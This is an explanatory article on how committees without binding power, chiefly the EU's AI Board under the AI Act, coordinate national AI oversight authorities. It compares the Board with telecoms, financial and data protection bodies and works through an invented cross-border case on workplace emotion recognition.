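# How committees without political authority coordinate national AI oversight bodies

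## National AI oversight bodies and why they need coordinating

A national AI oversight body is a public institution in one country that tests, supervises or regulates artificial intelligence. It may be a regulator, a unit inside a ministry or a government institute that tests AI models. Many countries have several such bodies, and companies sell the same AI systems across borders, so several institutions that do not answer to one another can oversee the same product. Governments have therefore set up coordinating bodies, which are committees or offices that help oversight bodies act consistently but have no authority over them.

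The European Union has an unusually detailed arrangement of this kind. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took effect on 1 August 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and obliges chatbot makers to let people know they are dealing with a machine. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The same text applies in all 27 member states, but national authorities enforce much of it. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) describes a hybrid of central and national enforcement in which the national part dominates, and reports researchers' concern that this could make enforcement uneven.

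### The kinds of oversight body

Article 70 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority.

Some high-risk AI systems need an outside check before their makers may sell them, and specialist organisations called conformity assessment bodies carry it out. A notifying authority assesses these bodies, approves those that are competent and independent, and monitors them afterwards, but does not test AI systems itself. It must notify the Commission and the other member states of each approval, which is why an approved body is called a "notified body".

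A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. It also takes complaints from any person or company with grounds to think someone has broken the law. A country may divide this work by sector, for example by leaving banks' AI systems to the financial regulator. One market surveillance authority then acts as the country's single point of contact on the AI Act for the public, the EU and other member states.

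Each government decides which institutions take on these roles, and their choices differ widely. In spring 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact included a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection body in Latvia and a telecoms regulator in Lithuania. Luxembourg had provisionally picked its data protection commission, and Spain a dedicated AI agency. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* compared 14 national plans as of July 2025, some of them unofficial drafts. The plans tended to concentrate the notifying role but spread market surveillance over several authorities, and relied mostly on existing institutions. A consumer regulator and a cybersecurity agency will bring different staff and habits to the same legal text, so the choice of institution is itself a source of inconsistency.

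Ministries write national AI policy and draft the laws that give the other authorities their powers, and sometimes they also supervise. Ireland's single point of contact is the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Since Article 70 requires a designated authority to act independently and impartially, a ministry that supervises has to keep that work separate from its policy work.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. They produce test results, which regulators and governments may or may not use. The United Kingdom opened the first institute in November 2023. It began with no power to give orders to companies and relied on developers' agreement for access to their models. Several countries have since founded their own institutes, and an international network links them. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible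 for technology, called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Data protection authorities, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.

### One product in three countries

An invented case shows how these bodies can hinder each other. A company sells software to chemical plants in Latvia, Italy and Austria. The software listens to workers on the plant's radio and alerts a supervisor when it infers from a worker's voice that the worker is panicking. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This software plainly infers emotions at work, but whether it does so for safety reasons is a matter of judgement.

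The Latvian authority looks at how plants use the software, finds that managers also receive a monthly score for each worker, and concludes that the ban applies. The Italian authority looks at the software's stated purpose and at accident records, and concludes that the safety exception applies. Each has demanded the same documentation and source code from the company and run its own tests, and neither has learned anything from the other. In Austria, a worker who objects to the software has no designated authority to complain to.

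The Austrian part of the case matches the real situation in late 2026. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In November 2026 the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Ευρώπη* (2026), reported that 16 of the 27 had still not properly done so. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and ten other governments had made only a provisional decision awaiting formal approval. Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints in August 2026, although the EU's rules applied there, according to the newspaper B.T. in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

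*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* traces the delays to three causes. In France, the competing authorities reportedly could not agree on how to divide the powers. Luxembourg's government sent parliament a bill months before the deadline, but parliament had not finished with it. In Germany, an early election delayed the decision.

The law provides a remedy for the conflict between Latvia and Italy. Under *Article 79* in SpringLex's copy of the law, an authority that believes a violation reaches beyond its territory must inform the Commission and the other member states. *Article 81* in the European Commission's text sets out the next steps. Once Latvia has given notice of its measure against the software, the Italian authority has 30 days to object. The Commission then consults the Latvian authority and the company, evaluates the measure, and decides within 60 days of the notice whether Latvia was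 right. If it was, every member state must restrict the software; otherwise, Latvia must withdraw its measure. These deadlines apply to banned practices. In other cases, the objection period is three months and the Commission has six months to decide.

This procedure covers only part of the problem because it starts only when an authority restricts a product. If an authority examines a product and finds nothing wrong, it takes no measure, so other authorities have nothing to object to. The procedure also doesn't start when authorities duplicate each other's tests or when a country has no authority. A coordinating body can work on these problems earlier by getting authorities to exchange files and agree on how to interpret the law before any of them decides.

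Enforcement on any scale began only in August 2026, so it is still uncertain how often authorities will contradict one another. The European Parliament and Council clearly consider the risk real. In their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, they urged the Commission and national authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

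### Political authority and administrative powers

Political authority is the power to make law, set government policy, allocate budgets or overrule another public body. The Commission uses such power when it makes Latvia withdraw its measure. Administrative powers include only convening meetings, collecting information, drafting documents, giving advice, publishing and organising joint work. A body with only these powers can influence what an authority does but cannot compel it.

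Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to report to the Commission every two years on its national authorities' funding and staff, and on whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board), a committee of member states' representatives, for discussion and possible recommendations. The Board can therefore tell a government that its regulator is too small, but it cannot pay for more inspectors.

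The reasons governments so often give these committees only administrative powers are partly inferred. One likely reason is that a national authority is funded by its own country and accountable to that country's courts and parliament. If a committee could overrule it, officials from other countries would in effect be making decisions for voters who could not remove them. Instructions from a committee of other governments would also be hard to reconcile with the authority's legal duty to act independently. Governments risk little by joining a committee that cannot bind them, so they agree quickly, even before anyone knows which cases the committee will face. Within the EU, the Commission can already settle some disputes, which weakens the case for giving a second body the power to do so.

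A committee of national authorities can be given binding powers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, can adopt binding decisions when its members disagree over certain cross-border cases. Member states accepted this arrangement for personal data but chose an advisory committee for AI.

### The European AI Board

*Article 65* in the European Commission's text establishes the AI Board, which has one representative for each member state, and Article 66 lists its tasks. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* summarises these as supporting coordination among national authorities, spreading expertise and good practice, helping to align administrative practices, and advising the Commission and member states on applying the law. The Board issues opinions, recommendations and shared documents, none of which binds a national authority.

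Researchers whom Marcelin cites regard the Board's tasks as limited to advice and coordination. The European Commission also calls it an advisory body, but credits it with a broader role in shaping AI policy, including advice on innovation and international partnerships. The Board has no power to decide for its members in either account.

The Board first met on 10 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act took effect, and met roughly every three months up to its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. It began work almost a year before member states had to name the authorities whose work it coordinates. On 1 August 2025, the day before that deadline, the European Commission, in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), described the Board as fully operational. A week earlier, 13 member states had not announced which authorities they would choose. For much of its first two years,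 the Board had fewer authorities to coordinate than the AI Act provided for.

### Who enforces what since August 2026

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is the Commission department responsible for general-purpose AI models and also serves as the Board's secretariat.

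| Enforcer | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Providers of general-purpose AI models; AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model; AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines |
| National authorities | Other AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems that EU institutions, bodies and agencies use |

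The second item in the AI Office's list has exceptions. National authorities still oversee AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

How much coordination a case needs depends on whether the AI Office or national authorities handle it. If the company in the invented example had also built the general-purpose model inside its software, the AI Office would handle the case, and the Latvian and Italian authorities would no longer have to reach the same answer separately. A market surveillance authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision can still send the Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, and must give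 reasons if it will not.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, soon after gaining its new powers, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. One set concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

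The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. It entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The regulation moved four deadlines.

| Obligation | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses that the law lists directly, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
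| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "regulatory sandbox", where companies test new AI systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The deadline for naming national authorities stayed at 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities had been set up late and technical standards were also late.

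The Omnibus left the Board's own articles, 65 and 66, unchanged, but its other amendments affect the Board. The Board must now adopt recommendations on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. Its formal role in assessing codes of practice, the voluntary rulebooks that providers of general-purpose models can use to show compliance, has shrunk. Under the 2024 version of Article 56, the AI Office and the Board assessed these codes together. Under the amended article, the Commission assesses them and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

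## What a committee can do without binding power

A coordinating committee's tools differ mainly in what an authority must do when it disagrees. The weakest is sharing information, which leaves each authority to draw its own conclusions. The intermediate tools are opinions that an authority may ignore, opinions it must consider seriously, and guidelines it must either follow or openly decline to follow. The strongest is a binding decision that settles a dispute, which the losing authority must carry out.

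In the invented case of the workplace software, the Latvian authority regards the software as a banned system for inferring workers' emotions, while the Italian authority accepts it as safety equipment. If a committee of all the national authorities sides with Latvia, what Italy must do depends on which instrument the committee uses.

### Exchange of information

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, requires authorities to record their in-depth product checks in a shared database, together with test reports and any corrective action. If the Latvian inspectors have done so, their Italian colleagues can read about the monthly worker scores before paying for their own tests. That may end the disagreement, because the two authorities had looked at different evidence. If the Italian authority already knows about the scores and still thinks the safety exception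 applies, more information will not help.

A committee can also collect information that no single authority holds. The AI Board's sub-group on standards surveyed its members about where they needed new or clearer technical standards in the following 12 months. According to the European Commission, each country sent one consolidated answer after consulting its authorities and experts, and the sub-group turned the answers into a report.

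### Opinions that authorities may ignore

An opinion goes further than an exchange of files because the committee takes a position on what the law means. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued such opinions for two decades. Article 29 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive created it as a purely advisory body. It could adopt opinions and warn the European Commission when national practices diverged. The Commission had to report how it had responded, but national authorities did not.

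The Working Party could coordinate its members' dispute with Google, but it could not compel the company to change its practices. In 2012 Google merged the privacy policies of about 60 services into one. The Working Party asked the French authority to investigate on behalf of all its members, and in October 2012 the authorities jointly sent Google a list of changes they wanted. Google did not make them. Six authorities then opened cases under their own national laws. Spain's authority fined Google €900,000 in December 2013, and France's fined it €150,000 the following month, the most that French law then allowed.

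The authorities shared the investigative work and agreed on what was wrong, which saved most of them from running their own investigation. They could not agree on a common penalty, partly because their national laws set different limits, and an advisory committee cannot resolve such differences.

In the invented case, the Italian authority could leave the committee's opinion unread without breaking any rule. It probably would not, since the company's lawyers and the Italian courts could read the opinion too.

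### Opinions that require "utmost account"

The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) is a committee of the EU's national telecoms regulators. Its founding regulation requires national regulators and the Commission to take "utmost account" of its opinions, guidelines and recommendations.

The EU's telecoms code builds this duty into a procedure. Suppose a national regulator wants to cap the price that a dominant operator charges its competitors for using its network:

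1. The regulator sends its draft, with reasons, to the Commission, BEREC and the other national regulators, who have one month to comment.
2. If the Commission has serious doubts about the draft, the regulator must wait up to three more months before adopting it.
3. BEREC gives its opinion on those doubts within the first six weeks. If it shares them, it works with the regulator on a better measure.
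4. The Commission can then recommend that the regulator amend or withdraw the draft. A regulator that keeps its draft must give its reasons.

The Commission can veto some other draft decisions, such as those on whether an operator is dominant, but it must first take utmost account of BEREC's opinion. BEREC therefore influences a binding decision that it cannot take itself.

The EU Court of Justice explained what "utmost account" means in a 2016 case between the Dutch operator KPN and the Dutch regulator. The case concerned a Commission recommendation, which carried the same duty. The Court held that a regulator must in principle follow such a recommendation, but may depart from it, giving reasons, if the recommended approach does not suit the circumstances. The duty is therefore stricter than the phrase suggests, at least where courts are willing to check the reasons. It is uncertain whether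 courts would apply the duty as strictly to a committee's opinion as to a Commission recommendation.

Under such a duty, the Italian authority could still allow the software, but it would have to address the committee's reasoning and explain what about the Italian plants justified a different result. A worker who challenged the decision in court could attack a weak explanation.

### Guidelines that an authority must follow or explain

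The EU has three financial supervisory authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. National supervisors hold the votes on the authorities' main boards. Each authority can issue guidelines to national supervisors, who must "make every effort" to comply.

Within two months of receiving a guideline, each national supervisor must declare whether it complies or intends to comply, and give its reasons if not. The European authority publishes any refusal and may also publish the reasons. In practice, the authorities publish tables listing each country's answer.

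Unlike the "utmost account" requirement, this procedure includes a deadline and a public record. A supervisor cannot quietly ignore a guideline, and a bank that operates in several countries can look up where a guideline applies. However, the tables show only what supervisors declare, and a supervisor that has declared compliance may still apply a guideline loosely.

Guidelines of this kind are not binding. The French banking federation challenged banking guidelines that the French supervisor had declared it would follow, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that they had no binding legal effect, so nobody could ask the EU courts directly to annul them. But national courts could ask the Court whether the guidelines were valid, and here it found that they were. A committee that issues such guidelines must still stay within its mandate.

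The Italian authority would have two months to say whether it accepted the committee's interpretation of the ban on emotion recognition. If it refused, companies and workers in every member state would know that Italy applied the ban differently.

### Binding settlement of disputes

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Article 29 Working Party on 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Its members were largely the same national authorities, and at its first meeting it endorsed 16 of the Working Party's guidelines. Unlike the Working Party, the EDPB has its own secretariat, can adopt binding decisions, and is an EU body with legal personality, which means it can sue and be sued.

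The GDPR made such decisions necessary by creating a lead authority. A company that operates across the EU now deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, which for many large technology companies is Ireland. Other authorities would not easily have accepted leaving the protection of their residents to the Irish regulator alone, so they needed some way to contest its decisions.

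The European Commission's original 2012 draft of the GDPR allowed the committee only to issue opinions, and let the Commission itself suspend a national authority's draft measure. Data protection authorities objected that this power would compromise their independence, since the Commission is a political institution. The European Parliament and the Council gave the final decision to the committee instead.

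Under Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR, the lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, who have four weeks to object. An objection must give reasons and show why the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB, which normally decides by a two-thirds majority. The lead authority then has one month to adopt a final decision on that basis. The EDPB can also settle disputes over which authority should lead, and cases in which an authority disregards a formal EDPB opinion.

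#### The WhatsApp fine

In December 2018, the Irish Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later, it circulated a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, including those of France, Italy and Hungary. The Irish regulator could not reach agreement with them, so it referred the case to the EDPB, which decided it on 28 July 2021.

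| | Irish draft, December 2020 | Final decision, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Time for WhatsApp to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Phone numbers of non-users, after WhatsApp converted them into codes | Not personal data | Personal data |
| General principle of transparency | No separate violation | Violated |

The EDPB told the Irish regulator to count additional violations, consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group, and choose a higher fine, but did not set the amount itself. The final fine was at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed. An advisory committee could have made the same criticisms, but the Irish regulator had already rejected many of the objections.

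#### What the courts have ruled

WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case because the EDPB's decision was only a step towards the Irish decision, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in February 2026, almost five years after the EDPB's decision. It held that a company can challenge such a decision directly and sent the case back to the General Court to examine the decision itself.

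The Irish regulator also tried to resist the EDPB, which had instructed it in December 2022 to investigate further how Meta's services handled sensitive data. The regulator argued in court that the EDPB had no power to order investigations, but in January 2025 the General Court ruled for the EDPB. Binding settlement can therefore determine what an authority investigates as well as what it decides, which intrudes substantially on how it uses its staff.

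### Where the AI Board's tasks fall

The AI Board's powers are far more limited. The table sorts by instrument the fifteen tasks in *Article 66*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and gives each task its letter in the law.

| Instrument | The Board's tasks under Article 66 |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information, training and joint work | Help coordinate authorities and support their joint activities (a); share expertise and good practice (b); promote AI literacy and public awareness (f); cooperate with other EU bodies (h) and with foreign authorities (i); help authorities build expertise (j); link regulatory sandboxes (k); receive member states' opinions on alerts and their enforcement experience (o) |
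| Non-binding opinions and guidance | Advise on implementation (c); help align administrative practices (d); issue recommendations and opinions (e); develop common criteria and benchmarks (g); contribute to guidance documents (l); advise on international matters (m); give opinions on alerts about general-purpose models (n) |
| Opinions requiring utmost account | None |
| Guidelines to follow or explain | None |
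| Binding settlement of disputes | None |

Some tasks could go in either of the first two rows. Aligning administrative practices, for instance, may mean comparing forms or recommending a common one.

The wording of Article 66 limits even the modest tasks. The Board can support joint activities by market surveillance authorities, such as investigating a risky product, only if the authorities concerned agree. It "may" perform each task, so it can also choose not to. But the list of tasks is broad, and the Board can issue an opinion on any matter relevant to the Act without being asked. It could therefore adopt a position on emotion recognition at work before Latvia and Italy had decided anything.

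The alerts in the last tasks come from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts that can warn the AI Office about dangerous general-purpose models. The Board gives the Commission its opinion on an alert, but the Commission decides what to do.

Other articles give some of the Board's opinions more weight. For example, the Commission must take utmost account of the Board's opinion on codes of practice. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended this duty to the Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. That guidance, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027. For several other guidelines, the Commission only has to "involve" the Board.

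Under telecoms law, both national regulators and the Commission have a duty to consider BEREC's opinions, whereas these provisions of the AI Act place such a duty only on the Commission. National authorities that advise companies on the AI Act have a much looser duty under the amended Article 70, which is to take the Board's guidance into account "as appropriate". The Commission, as the EU's central enforcer, therefore has a stronger formal duty to consider the Board's views than the national bodies the Board coordinates do.

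### The adequacy assessments

The Board's most consequential formal acts so far concern two codes of practice, one for general-purpose AI models and one for AI-generated content. The second sets out how providers should mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and how organisations that use AI systems should label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

The 2024 wording of Article 56, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the AI Office and the Board to make the assessments and publish their conclusions. Article 50 extended the procedure to codes on AI-generated content.

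The Board drafted neither code. Thirteen independent experts wrote the first, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Commission reports that the AI Office appointed six independent experts for the second code. The first draft of that code went out for comment in December 2025 and the second in March 2026.

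| | General-purpose AI | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Final code published | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Board's assessment | 1 August 2025 | 9 July 2026 |
| Result | Adequate | Adequate |
| Who mainly enforces the obligations | AI Office | National authorities, and the AI Office for systems under its supervision |

The Board's assessment followed the Commission's in each case. The Commission's 2025 opinion noted that the Board would issue a separate one, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* records that the Commission gave its opinion on 8 July 2026 and the Board followed a day later. The Board had about three weeks to review the final text of the first code and four for the second, although member states could follow the drafting before that. The assessments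 are evidence that the Board can reach a common position on time, but only weak evidence of independent scrutiny, since the Board has yet to disagree with the Commission over a code.

#### What followed in law

Once the AI Office and the Board had found the first code adequate, providers could rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opted out of a chapter lost this benefit for the matters it covered.

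The European Commission gives a similar account of the second code in *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Companies signed on the condition that both the Commission and the Board assessed the code positively, and without those assessments, adherence would not have had the same legal and supervisory value. A refusal by the Board would therefore have had consequences for signatories, even though the Board had no power over them.

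The European Parliament and Council describe the codes' legal effect as limited and note that they give no "presumption of conformity", the assumption that a product meeting certain official technical standards also meets the law. Following the code is therefore good evidence of compliance, but an authority can still find a violation. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, adds that authorities may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine, and that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information.

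The second assessment matters more for coordination among national authorities. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so national authorities had no enforcement decisions for the first code to coordinate. Many national authorities share enforcement of the rules on AI-generated content, which the second code covers. A company that marks its images as that code recommends can now cite the same document in Latvia and in Italy. Each authority can still investigate, but if it rejected the code's methods, it would contradict an assessment in which its own country's representative took part.

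#### After the Omnibus

The Board adopted its second assessment 18 days before the Digital Omnibus entered into force, and that assessment will probably be the last of its kind. The Commission now consults the Board and then makes a single assessment, which has the same legal effects. The Board still helps monitor whether the codes for general-purpose models achieve their aims, but it can no longer withhold an assessment that the law requires.

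The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. If the Commission finds a code on AI-generated content inadequate, it can still set common rules through an implementing act. A separate committee of member states votes on such acts and can block them, so governments would have more formal power there than they have in the AI Board.

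### Where disputes between authorities go instead

Under the AI Act, disputes over national measures, such as Latvia's restriction on the workplace software, go to the Commission. The Commission can also open the procedure itself if it considers a national measure contrary to EU law.

Under Article 79, as reproduced by SpringLex, the measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another authority objects within the deadline. An authority without the staff to read other countries' notices therefore loses its chance to object.

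When the Commission examines a measure, it sometimes finds that the problem lies in a technical standard that the company followed correctly. The Commission then starts a separate procedure to correct the standard, according to *Article 81* in the European Commission's text. The law firm CMS, in *EU AI Act*, notes that the scientific panel supports the AI Office in these disputes. Article 81 gives the AI Board no role. The Board could issue an opinion on its own initiative, but the Commission would have no special duty to consider it.

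The procedure resembles the one lawmakers rejected for data protection, since both give a political institution the final say over independent national regulators. It also has a different trigger from the GDPR's procedure.

| | GDPR, Article 65 | AI Act, Article 81 |
|---|---|---|
| What other authorities can contest | A draft decision, including one they find too lenient | A restriction that an authority has already placed on a product |
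| Who decides | The EDPB | The Commission |
| Usual time limit | One month, or two in complex cases | Six months, or 60 days for banned practices |
| What follows | The lead authority adopts a decision on that basis | Every member state restricts the product, or the first one lifts its measure |

The WhatsApp case arose because other authorities thought the Irish draft decision was too mild. Authorities cannot raise that complaint under Article 81, because when one of them clears a product, there is no measure for the others to object to.

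Disagreements between a national authority and the AI Office follow a different procedure. When an authority asks the Office to act against a company the Office supervises, the Office must take utmost account of the request. The Office must in turn notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market. Neither can overrule the other, because the law assigns each system to one of them.

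### Whether the Board should have a binding power

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, see the Board's lack of binding power as a possible weakness. In data protection, they note, the EDPB's binding decisions became critical in dealing with the Irish regulator's contentious rulings on big technology companies. They argue that some authorities may interpret the AI Act just as idiosyncratically and that the Board will be unable to correct them, so the law may apply unevenly. They worry most about the use of AI to identify people at a distance, for instance with facial recognition in public places. The AI Act restricts this practice, which a government with weak democratic controls could abuse to suppress legitimate protest.

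The WhatsApp figures support the first part of the argument. Eight authorities had told the Irish regulator that they disagreed, but the fine changed substantially only after a body with the power to overrule the regulator stepped in. The gap in Article 81 makes the concern more serious, because the Commission's procedure does not cover an authority that does too little.

The Omnibus, which came after Novelli and colleagues wrote, weakens the comparison. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, and for AI in very large online platforms. Many of the technology companies behind the Irish disputes offer such systems, and for those systems one lenient national authority cannot weaken enforcement for every other country.

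Giving the AI Board a copy of the EDPB's dispute power would also do little about their example of surveillance. That power applies when data processing affects people in several countries and their authorities object. A police force that scans faces at a demonstration may affect only its own country's residents, so no foreign authority would have standing to object. Data protection in policing also falls under a separate directive, under which the EDPB can only advise. The Board would need to be able to review a member state's domestic decisions on its own initiative, which the EDPB cannot do. At present the main EU remedy is for the Commission to take the member state to the Court of Justice for failing to apply the law, which is usually slow.

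The case for keeping the AI Board advisory rests partly on who its members are. The EDPB consists of data protection authorities whose independence the EU treaties guarantee, so its decisions about an authority are made by fellow independent regulators. Governments appoint the AI Board's members, some of whom come from ministries. If the Board could overrule a market surveillance authority, governments would gain power over a regulator that the AI Act requires to act independently. Novelli and colleagues see political representation as one of the Board's functions and cite it as a reason not to merge the Board with the AI Office.

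Binding power would also change how the Board works. The Board would probably need legal personality and lawyers to defend its decisions, and the WhatsApp litigation suggests that companies would contest them at every opportunity. Members might also become more guarded. An official on an advisory committee takes little risk in admitting to colleagues that a national case is weak, but might stay silent if those colleagues could later vote to reverse the decision. This effect is plausible but hard to test.

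These objections are much weaker against the follow-or-explain procedure. It overrules nobody and would require no new body, and independent financial supervisors have worked under it since 2011. If the Board could issue guidelines on the banned practices under this procedure, the Italian authority would have to state publicly that it read the emotion ban more narrowly than the other authorities, even if it never took a measure against the software. That would expose some of the lenient decisions that Article 81 misses. The procedure would not stop a government determined to ignore the law, and the EU legislature would have to give the Board the power to issue such guidelines.

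## Who sits on the committee: rank and mandate

A committee that cannot compel national authorities depends on its members to put its conclusions into practice at home. How far they can do so depends on their rank and mandate. Rank is a member's seniority, which determines what the member can promise without asking a superior. Mandate is the tasks and limits that the law or a government sets for the member's institution.

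Senior committee members often have less technical knowledge than junior ones. Suppose a committee proposes that all authorities test workplace software, such as the panic detector in the invented case, on the same voice recordings. The head of a ministry department can agree on the spot to pay for the tests but may be unable to judge the recordings. An engineer who tests audio software may notice that all the speakers are young men but has to ask superiors before agreeing to anything. A committee of department heads can therefore agree quickly on a poor test, while a committee of engineers may design a good one and then wait for superiors in 27 countries to approve it.

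Differences in mandate are harder to work around, because promotion and training do not remove them. A ministry official speaks for a minister and can receive instructions on how to vote. An official from an independent regulator may have to refuse such instructions. The regulator's independence also limits what the ministry can promise. If its official agrees in committee that panic detectors are illegal, the regulator at home must still decide each case on the evidence. The regulator's official can explain how inspectors will handle such cases but cannot promise a new law or a bigger budget.

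### The AI Board's single seat

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 65 gives each member state's representative on the Board a three-year term, renewable once. The representative must have the powers needed to contribute actively to the Board's work and must be the country's contact point for the Board. The representative must also be empowered to help the country's AI authorities act consistently, for example by collecting data from them. The article does not specify whether the representative should come from a ministry or a regulator.

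These conditions mainly concern rank. A junior official whom the financial regulator could ignore would not meet them. However, each government judges for itself whether its representative qualifies, and neither Article 65 nor the Board's rules of procedure let the other members reject a representative. The conditions do less to secure a mandate, because the power to help authorities act consistently does not include the power to instruct them.

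The European Artificial Intelligence Board's rules (2024) describe its members as "high-level representatives" but do not define "high-level". They also let each country name one alternate and bring national experts, and they distinguish several kinds of participant.

| Participant | Part in the discussion | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Full | One per country |
| Alternate | Stands in for the member | Yes, in the member's place |
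| National expert | Accompanies the member but does not represent the member | No |
| Observer | Can join the discussion and offer expertise | No |
| Invited expert or authority | Can offer expertise if the chair permits, but cannot help formulate the Board's position | No |

A government can involve two institutions by choosing its member from one, such as a ministry, and its alternate from another, such as a regulator. The country still has one vote, which the two officials cannot split.

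The limits on delegations affect how much technical knowledge reaches the meeting. The AI Office may restrict each country to two people at in-person meetings, and the maximum for virtual and hybrid meetings is four. At least one must be the member or the alternate, so a country cannot send an engineer alone. Members must give the AI Office the names and functions of their experts five days in advance, and can request extra places, with reasons, by the same deadline. The Commission pays travel costs only in exceptional cases and for one person per country. A country with separate regulators for banking, medical devices and workplaces will usually be unable to send all of them. In March 2025 the Board decided to create a group to review its rules, so these details may have changed since.

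The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's first meeting shows which institutions represented each country. Delegations from 22 of the 27 countries included a ministry or a central government office, such as Austria's Federal Chancellery. The other five, Denmark, Italy, Portugal, Romania and Spain, sent agencies, and Spain also sent someone from its diplomatic mission to the EU. In 14 countries the whole delegation came from a single ministry or government office. Spain's AI supervision agency was the only institution on the list that a government had created specifically to supervise AI.

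The list predates the deadline for naming national authorities and does not identify the voting members, so it is weak evidence of who holds the seats now. But it shows that a country's seat and its enforcement work can end up in different institutions. Latvia and Lithuania each sent a ministry to the meeting, but Latvia later chose a consumer protection body as its single point of contact, and Lithuania chose a telecoms regulator.

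The Board partly makes up for its members' limited technical knowledge through briefings. According to the minutes of its third meeting (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025), members described difficulty finding technical experts for their national systems, and the AI Office's safety team briefed them on recent developments in AI. The Office planned two online briefings for the following month, one on the draft code for general-purpose models and one on guidelines on the definition of an AI system and banned practices. Briefings help senior officials ask better questions, but they also make members depend on the AI Office for the knowledge they need to criticise documents the Office is working on.

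### Observers

Observers supply knowledge and contacts without changing the balance of votes. Article 65 of the AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor an observer on the Board. The Supervisor enforces the Act against EU institutions but has no vote, probably because votes on the Board belong to member states and it represents none of them.

The Board's rules give permanent observer status to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market without being EU members. Their officials can contribute to meetings. At the Board's second meeting, for example, Norway and Austria gave presentations on AI literacy, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024).

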